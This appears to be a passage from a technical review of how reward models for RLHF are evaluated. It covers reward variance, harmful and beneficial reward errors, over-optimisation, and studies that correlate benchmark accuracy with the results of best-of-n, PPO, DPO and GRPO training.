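In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish these two formulas, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The experiments selected among sampled answers and did not train a policy.

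Nearly all of these measurements use another model, called the gold model, as the true reward. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this is because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. The curves therefore don't show any difference between what the gold model rewards and what people want.

### When direct evaluation is enough

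Direct evaluation is safest when the policy stays close to the tested distribution. If no output is more than k times as common under the policy as it was in the test, no type of error can be more than k times as common either. Choosing the best of four answers with the 98% accurate reward, where k is 4, gives a bad answer 3.9% of the time, which may be acceptable. At k = 100 the limit is 100%, so the test no longer rules out any rate of bad answers. Reinforcement learning has no limit on k unless the training method imposes one.

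A tester can extend the range by examining high-scoring outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a policy's performance depends on how accurate the reward is among the best outputs, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average rewards misses errors there. If about 1% of 10,000 sampled answers are bad and those answers have the highest scores, a tester who labels the top 100 would find that almost all of them are bad, while one who labels 100 at random would find about one bad answer.

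This only works for faults that the starting policy produces often enough to appear in the sample. Wang, Du and colleagues trained some policies that ended up 64 nats from the starting policy. At that distance, every output of the trained policy can be one that the starting policy would produce about once in 6 × 10²⁷ attempts. To find out how the reward scores such outputs, the tester has to sample them from a policy trained on the reward.

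## How a less accurate reward can train a better policy

A reward function with high ranking accuracy sometimes trains a bad policy, and one with lower accuracy can train a better policy in the same number of steps. Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, but the size of the gap between their scores affects how fast a policy learns.

### Why small gaps slow learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect through *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own outputs for a given prompt. It is low when the policy's usual outputs all get nearly the same score.

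Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in whatever direction raises its average reward fastest. In the simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training then changes the logit of y at the rate

π(y) × (r̂(y) − V)

where r̂ is the learned reward and V is its average over the policy's outputs. If every common output scores close to V, the policy hardly moves.

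Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a question, and two learned rewards, P and Q, score them.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's answers | 49% | 49% | 2% | |
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| P | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |

At the start of training, the average true reward rises by 0.0016 per unit of time under P and by 0.060 under Q, about 37 times as fast. P gives nearly the same reward to A and B, which make up 98% of the answers. Q gives them very different rewards, and its one mistake involves an answer the model rarely gives. The reward variance is 0.019 for P and 0.245 for Q.

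If the model instead gives B 2% of the time and C 49% of the time, the rates are 0.120 under P and 0.060 under Q. P is now better for training, although neither reward's accuracy has changed.

Razin and colleagues proved a general limit on speed. Let v be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

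constant × v^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance v by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time needed for a given increase in reward ten times longer. This limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Its constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its parameters. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

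They also proved that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training on a reward that misranks almost every pair of outputs is fast. The fast reward gives one good output by far the highest score and ranks the others in the reverse of their true order. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. This second proof assumes that each output has its own logit, and both proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

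### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They learned five rewards from different mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's outputs and comparisons between outputs in a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the outputs for any prompt. The table shows three of the learned rewards, the true reward and the shrunken one.

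| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

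Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. Early in training, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward, and over-optimisation could reverse them.

The shrunken reward is artificial because using it is close to training on only half the prompts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more natural case. A judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed test set, but it gave nearly the same score to all the answers within each of the eight groups examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more, and training on them produced the strongest policy in the comparison.

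In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early gain in learned reward and 0.83 with the early gain in true reward. Accuracy on the dataset's outputs had a correlation of −0.51 with the early gain in true reward. These figures come from a handful of rewards, including the one built to make training slow. In three repeats with a smaller model, variance had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in learned reward, but only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true reward. Variance therefore predicts how fast a policy will increase the learned reward better than it predicts whether the true reward will also increase.

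Razin and colleagues then trained several starting policies on four publicly available rewards. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of the policies, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on the dataset | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
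| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 86.0% | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward worked best for each policy. The most accurate reward, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, ranked first for one policy and last for another. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate, had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest gain in learned reward, but little of that gain carried over to the true reward.

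These runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. When the researchers switched to GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B fell from first to last for the fine-tuned Llama model, but the differences under GRPO were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Why rescaling is not a simple cure

Multiplying a reward by a constant above 1 raises its variance, but it also magnifies any noise in the training updates. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. Scaling would also only partly fix P in the first example. With P's variance scaled up to match Q's, the true reward would still rise about ten times more slowly than under Q, because most of P's variance comes from the rare answer C.

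For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two answers that score 0.501 and 0.499 then have the same effect on training as two that score 0.9 and 0.1. This helps if the small gap reflects a real difference in quality, but otherwise the policy learns from noise.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates grows as reward variance shrinks. In experiments from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improved results when rewards were noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division speeds up learning under certain assumptions, and it reports the most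 consistent benefit in the middle of training on mathematics problems. According to *MMR1* (2025), prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO, so variance matters even with the division.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A low score for the right output can also speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training.

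| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce the bad output |
| A common bad output scores above the policy's average but below the best output | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it for a long time |
| An output's score is wrong but still below the policy's average | Benign, unless the output is the best one: training makes the output rarer anyway |
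| An output that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Benign: the output has almost no influence on training |
| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy does not get stuck on it |

The fourth row doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that training leads a policy to rare errors. The proof behind the row covers only a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer an output must be for the proof to apply. An error in 1% of outputs is common enough for a policy to find during training.

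Shang and colleagues illustrate the beneficial error with five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the policy starts by giving the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%. They compared training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that gives the mediocre output −1. The formula for the logits gives these starting rates:

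| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's average reward | 0 | −0.9 |
| Change in the best output's logit | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Change in the mediocre output's logit | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Change in each bad output's logit | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, because the policy gives the mediocre output ten times as often. The mediocre output comes to dominate, and the best output's probability falls below 0.1% before it recovers. It recovers slowly because an output's logit changes in proportion to its own probability. Under the altered reward, only the best output's logit rises, so the policy shifts towards that output without first favouring the mediocre one.

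The altered reward gives the mediocre output the same score as the bad ones, so it ranks only four of the seven unequal pairs correctly (57%). Its starting variance is also lower, at 0.19 compared with 0.82 for the true reward. The true reward is slow here because its variance collapses later, once the policy gives the mediocre output almost every time, and not because its variance starts low. Shang and colleagues proved that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

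Training on the altered reward gives a better policy only if the run is long enough. At first, the average true reward rises by 0.23 per unit of time when training on the true reward and falls slightly when training on the altered one. Someone with a small training budget who would accept the mediocre output should use the true reward.

The theory's main simplifications are a single prompt, exact gradients, and output logits that are linear functions of fixed features. The theorem about mediocre outputs also assumes that different outputs have unrelated features, so learning to give one doesn't directly make another more likely. If a mediocre output is similar to the best one, rewarding it may not hinder learning the best one, and if the two are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre one may even be necessary.

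Shang and colleagues found a related effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model got half a point for each rule it followed, it learned only the easier one. When it got a point only for following both, it learned both rules in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Both schemes tended to work when the two rules were about equally easy at the start, and partial credit sometimes worked even when one rule was much easier.

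### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Each test example has a preferred output y⁺ and one or more worse outputs y⁻. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if every y⁻ scores below y⁺. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts it as correct if

highest r̂(y⁻) < max(r̂(y⁺), V̄)

where V̄ is the average learned reward of the policy's own outputs to that prompt, estimated from ten samples. For example, suppose y⁺ scores 2, y⁻ scores 3 and V̄ is 5. Ordinary accuracy counts a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will make both outputs rarer. This is too lenient if y⁺ is the best output available, which the labels alone can't show.

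To test harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, using RLOO with three runs per combination. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gains in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

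The next table shows the gain in true reward from choosing the reward with the highest accuracy of each kind.

| Starting policy | Best of the 13 rewards | Chosen by ordinary accuracy | Chosen by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.257 | 2.187 | 2.187 |

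The reward chosen using harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama models, but for OLMo it was worse than the one chosen using ordinary accuracy. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical, probably because an untuned model's outputs score so low on average that few test outputs score lower.

The weak correlations partly reflect how similar the rewards were. Their ordinary accuracies, measured on 500 prompts, ranged only from 77.8% to 86.4%, and ten of the 13 gains for Qwen were between 2.17 and 2.26. Small errors can change the ranking of rewards this close together.

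The effect of training on one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, differed between starting policies by far more than noise could explain. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% for every starting policy. It was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo, with a gain of 0.281, but it lowered the true reward by 1.945 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and by 0.969 for Qwen. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this, since it was 85.0% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, higher than for several rewards that trained good policies. *R-Align* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two reward models had comparable benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained on one kept improving while the policy trained on the other collapsed.

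Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with different prompts, predicted training results even less well than accuracy on the training prompts. The reward with the highest benchmark accuracy, 73.9%, produced the smallest gain of all 13 rewards for OLMo. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest, 38.7%, yet produced the second-largest gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. internlm2-1_8b-reward did have a low accuracy of 46.7%, but any cutoff that excluded it would also have excluded RM-Gemma-2B.

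### What accuracy is still good for

The best reward for training depends on the starting policy and the algorithm, so no single accuracy figure can rank rewards for every use. Accuracy measures whether a reward ranks outputs correctly, which matters more the longer training lasts. Q and the altered reward in the five-output example have many errors, but both give the best output the highest score, so a policy trained for long enough still learns to produce it. If a reward scored a bad output highest, the policy would learn to produce that output instead. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate rewards are usually less prone to over-optimisation. In their experiments, policies trained on accurate rewards also typically stayed closer to the starting policy for the same gain in true reward.

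For best-of-n sampling, they proved that no reward can do better than a perfectly accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them do no harm. If the samples are B and C from the first example, P correctly selects B and Q selects C, even though Q trained the original policy faster.

If the reward ranks outputs correctly but gives them scores that are too close together, longer training or more samples per prompt may help. If it gives a bad output the highest score, the reward itself has to change.

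## Whether accuracy predicts training results in language models

The examples so far show that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does so among ordinary reward models. To find out, several research groups have measured the accuracy of a set of reward models, optimised a language model against each one, and calculated the correlation between accuracy and training results. If the correlation were close to 1, nobody would need to train policies to choose a reward model. The published correlations range from below zero to 0.87.

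### Ten reward models with reversed labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of one language model on comparison data, reversing a different share of the labels for each copy to produce reward models of varying quality. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs.

They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark with 2,733 distinct prompts, each with a better and a worse response. To estimate regret, they optimised the same starting policy π₀ against both rewards with the same settings. If π is the result of optimising the learned reward and π\* the result of optimising the true one, then

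Share of gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

For example, if a policy's true reward is 2 before training, 10 after training on the true reward and 8 after training on the learned one, the learned reward gives 75% of the possible gain.

The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.75 between accuracy and best-of-n sampling results, and 0.61 between accuracy and PPO results. Kendall's τ was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Leaving ties aside, the more accurate of two reward models therefore gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and about 73% with PPO. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the policy could move far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors there.

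Reversing labels at random should produce mostly random errors, which makes this a favourable test for accuracy. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then accuracy a would determine how much true reward each extra point of learned reward brings:

True gain per point = sin²(180° × (a − ½))

An accuracy of 75% would give 0.5 points, and 90% would give 0.9. The measured results included outliers far from this curve. For some pairs of rewards, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation increased, but for others with similar accuracy it clearly fell. Since random noise alone can't cause a decline, some errors must have been systematic.

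### Which test examples predict best

Wen and colleagues also varied the test set to see which examples made accuracy a better predictor of regret. They sampled several responses to each prompt, sorted them by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted regret best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and top responses with middling ones for PPO. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so the learned reward has to be accurate on responses better than those the starting policy usually gives.

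Which model had written the responses mattered less. Accuracy on test sets made only of the policy's own responses had a correlation of 0.64 with results for best-of-n, lower than the original benchmark's 0.75, and 0.65 with results for PPO, slightly higher than the original 0.61.

Ranking five responses per prompt predicted regret a little better than comparing two. Kendall's τ between the learned and true rankings of the five responses correlated at 0.69 with PPO results, compared with 0.64 for accuracy on single pairs. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labellers who make mistakes, extra responses per prompt helped somewhat for best-of-n but had no significant benefit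 for PPO.

The correlation between accuracy and PPO results kept falling as the researchers reworded a larger share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. Rewording had less effect on the correlation for best-of-n.

They then split the prompts into five categories and compared accuracy in each category with regret in each category. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations.

| Result being predicted | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on code | Accuracy on safety |
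|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, best-of-n | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics, PPO | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Code, best-of-n | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Code, PPO | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

With best-of-n, mathematics results depended mainly on accuracy on mathematics prompts, but with PPO, accuracy on safety prompts predicted them better. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one policy on all of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the prompt categories may influence each other during this training. If the same happens when one policy learns many goals, a reward's accuracy on one goal may be a poor predictor of how well the policy will do on that goal.

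### A training experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues used another model in place of human preferences, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model ranked highest became the preferred response, and one picked at random from its ranking became the rejected one. They then trained the copy on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which doesn't generate new responses during training.

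The researchers put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified models. The nine policies' scores ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The untrained model scored 1,178, so training on four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement.

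Frick and colleagues then tried 12 metrics, looking for one that takes little compute and would have predicted these scores. Seven compared the reward models with 16,038 earlier human votes on answers from 20 chat models, and five used questions with checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among the checkable questions, the mathematics ones were the most predictive.

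Some metrics that sound just as sensible had correlations near zero with training results. One compared a reward model's ranking of the 20 chat models with the ranking from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest of the nine reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes and the policy trained on it scored 1,173. Averaging over thousands of answers cancels out many mistakes, so a reward model can rank the chat models correctly while often choosing the wrong answer, and DPO learns from those individual choices.

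The figure of 0.77 is probably due partly to luck, because it comes from the best of many combinations of metrics and prompt categories, which the researchers compared using only nine policies. Two of the reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, had both the highest accuracy and the best policies. Without them, the correlation for accuracy over all the votes, calculated from the published scores, falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and several co-authors had also worked on Athene, although the Arena users didn't know which model they were voting for.

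Human voters also tend to favor longer answers. A rule that picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. The policy trained on one of those three, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, was still the fourth best.

### Good at choosing answers, poor for training

The largest study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), covers both best-of-n and PPO. It introduces a harder benchmark built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

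For the best-of-n test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. A high correlation is not very surprising, since the benchmark's task of picking the best of four answers is almost the same as picking the best of 16. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark produce larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics.

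Malik and colleagues then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by the model and data that the researchers built them from.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu, with prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
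| 3 poor ones built from Tulu | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, but they barely improved the policy. Among the nine in the top row, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score made practically no difference to the policy. The PPO results come from each run's best checkpoint, which may hide some over-optimisation later in training.

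Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and PPO results. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation is −0.72. For best-of-16, it stays positive without those three, at 0.65. The benchmark therefore identifies very bad reward models for PPO but doesn't help to choose among the rest. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four older measures of accuracy, so the problem isn't specific to their questions.

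They conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy, and they recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The evidence for this rule comes from one policy. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best Llama policy despite coming from an unrelated family, but that experiment used DPO, which may be less sensitive to the mismatch.

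### Testing the right skill and the right reasons

A benchmark may also fail to predict training results because it measures the wrong skill. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions about the knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO on each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on cultural tasks in many languages.

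Accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (r² above 0.6, a correlation above 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, accounted for less than 10% (r² below 0.1, a correlation weaker than 0.32). General questions in the right language therefore predicted results much less well than questions about the culture. Part of CARB's advantage may arise because GPT-4o helped to write and check the benchmark and also graded the policies' answers on two of the three final tasks.

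*R-Align* tests generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing the better of two responses. A model can pick the right response for a bad reason, for example by preferring a comforting answer because it has bullet points. *R-Align* therefore introduces a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the right response and its explanation matches a reference explanation. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, prepares the reference explanations and judges whether the explanations match.

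The two reward models whose policies diverged despite similar accuracy had different fidelity scores. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the score was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Across three benchmarks and apparently seven reward models, the correlation with training results was 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score.

Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations with training results of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better, but accuracy also appears useful. Two of the six were trained to give explanations that match the references, so the comparison partly tests whether that training method works.

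### Why the correlations disagree

With so few reward models, chance alone can produce very different correlations. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r from n models, one first converts r to

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back. The experiments by Shang and colleagues gave correlations below 0.4 with 13 reward models. For r = 0.4 and n = 13, z is 0.42 and the margin is 0.62, so z lies between −0.20 and 1.04. The interval for the correlation is therefore −0.19 to 0.78, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. It would take 25 reward models for an observed correlation of 0.4 to rule out zero.

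| Measure of accuracy | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Human votes, Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| CARB, Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 17 | GRPO | above 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 for r = 0.77 |
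| HelpSteer3, *R-Align* | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |

The intervals overlap so much that the studies that trained policies may not disagree. The formula for the intervals assumes that the results have no extreme outliers, so the interval of 0.37 to 0.89 for PPO doesn't reflect that the correlation turns negative without three of the models. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs aren't, because they come from only ten reward models.

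The correlation also depends on how much the reward models vary in quality. It will be high in a set that includes deliberately bad models, because almost any test can separate them from good ones. Someone choosing among the leading reward models faces a much narrower range. Frick and colleagues picked their nine reward models partly for high scores on RewardBench, and within that group the benchmark's correlation with the human votes was negative.

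How well accuracy predicts training results depends on the optimiser. Both studies that compared best-of-n with PPO found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better. It also depends on how closely the test matches the training. Accuracy was less predictive when the prompts differed, when the benchmark tested another skill or when the reward model came from a different line of models.

Most of these researchers were testing a benchmark or metric of their own, and these generally did better than the older alternatives. The researchers could choose the reward models, the final tasks and the way of combining scores, and any of these choices can unintentionally favour a new benchmark. Malik and colleagues are a partial exception, since they report that their own benchmark fails to predict PPO results among decent reward models.

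### Best-of-n as an intermediate test

Best-of-n sampling can be used to test a reward function. It searches for high-scoring outputs, which a fixed accuracy test doesn't do, but it needs no policy training. The tester samples outputs for each prompt, labels them once and reuses them for any number of reward models. This let Malik and colleagues test 113 reward models with best-of-n, while they tested only 17 with PPO.

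One set of samples is enough to show what happens as n grows. Suppose the tester has N labelled outputs for a prompt and ranks them by learned reward, with the highest score first. If someone draws n of them at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the output in place i wins with probability

C(N − i, n − 1)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a reward model scores four outputs and gives its highest score to the only bad one. The chance of selecting the bad output is 25% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2, 75% for n = 3 and 100% for n = 4. The quality of the selected output falls as n rises, which is the sign of over-optimisation. Frick and colleagues drew such curves for up to 32 responses per prompt, and on programming problems many of the reward models they tested showed a decline.

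The test works only if the policy's outputs vary in quality. Malik and colleagues first used stronger language models to generate the answers, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the reward model's choice among them to reveal much about it, so they switched to a weaker language model.

Best-of-n also searches much less widely than reinforcement learning can, since choosing from 32 outputs gives a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 nats from the starting policy. Testing with best-of-n also can't reveal whether a reward's scores are too close together for a policy to learn quickly.

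In Malik and colleagues' results, the two reward models with by far the lowest best-of-16 scores, 20.8 and 39.7, also produced the two worst policies. But the policy trained on the reward model with the next lowest score, 48.0, reached 60.2, while the policy trained on the one with the highest score, 56.4, reached only 54.5. Choosing by best-of-n score could have avoided training on the two worst reward models, but it would have led to the wrong choice among the rest.

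## The cost of training a policy for every goal

Best-of-n sampling is a cheap test because a language model can already answer any prompt. A robot arm that has never put a cup on a shelf has no good attempts to choose from, so the tester has to train a policy. If each goal gets its own policy, then

Total cost = rewards × goals × seeds × cost per run

Comparing 10 reward functions on 200 household goals, with 3 seeds each, would take 10 × 200 × 3 = 6,000 training runs. The neural-network agents in Booth and colleagues' small grid took 3 to 11 minutes per run. Even at that speed, the 6,000 runs would take 300 to 1,100 hours of computing.

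Robot tasks usually need much longer runs. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used 30 million steps per run to train a simulated human body. At 30 steps per second, each run covers more than 11 days of simulated time. They trained a separate policy for each of 45 rewards and 50 target poses, with 5 seeds each, for a total of 475 runs. For copying recorded movements, they used one seed because there were so many movements.

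Direct evaluation with 50 labelled trajectories per goal requires 10 × 200 × 50 = 100,000 reward evaluations, which take about 28 hours at one second each. Labelling may take longer than the computing. At one minute per trajectory, a person would need 167 hours to label all 10,000, but the tester can reuse the labels. Testing an eleventh reward function directly would require 10,000 more evaluations and no new labels, while testing it by training would require 600 more runs. If people judge the trained policies, watching ten attempts by each of 6,000 policies also requires 60,000 judgements.

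In practice, researchers train on far fewer goals. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward learned from videos by adding it to the benchmark's own reward on 16 robot tasks. On the 12 tasks from one benchmark, the benchmark's reward alone led to a final success rate of 56.8%. Adding the learned reward raised the rate to 94.3%, while adding VIPER, an older learned reward, lowered it to 39.9%. These results show whether a learned reward is a useful addition, but not whether it would be enough by itself.

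### Why one goal cannot stand for the rest

Training on a single goal would cut the 6,000 runs to 30, but the result may not hold for other goals. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give a simple example in *Do we use the Right Measure?*. A robot drives to a destination at constant speed and chooses how tightly to turn. Its reward is a weighted sum of penalties for path length and jerky movement. The user weights both penalties at 0.5. The weights are 0.4 and 0.6 in estimate A, and 0.6 and 0.4 in estimate B.

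The table shows how much true reward the robot earns when it follows the best path under each set of weights. *Relative reward* compares this with the best possible reward, so 1 is perfect.

| Weights | True reward, goal 1 | Relative reward, goal 1 | True reward, goal 2 | Relative reward, goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
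| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

(The paper prints B's last figure as .1, evidently a misprint, since B earns the best possible reward there.)

A tester who trained only on the first goal would choose A, because its regret is 0.08 and B's is 0.52. On the second goal, A has a regret of 0.17 and B has none. If more than about 72% of the robot's future goals resemble the second one, B is the better choice. Comparing the weights doesn't help, because A and B are equally far from the user's weights.

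Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that both kinds of test can fail completely. Their first theorem, on comparing weights, shows that the loss of true reward has no upper limit unless the estimated weights point in exactly the same direction as the true ones, however close the two are. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the estimate is 0.49 and 0.51. A path that is 1,000 points worse on the first feature and 970 points better on the second loses 15 points of true reward, but it looks 4.7 points better under the estimate. If the differences between the paths are ten times larger, so is the loss. In a real kitchen, the size of the room would limit the loss.

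The second theorem shows that even if an estimate yields almost all the available reward on the training goal, its relative reward on some test goals is only guaranteed to be at least 0.

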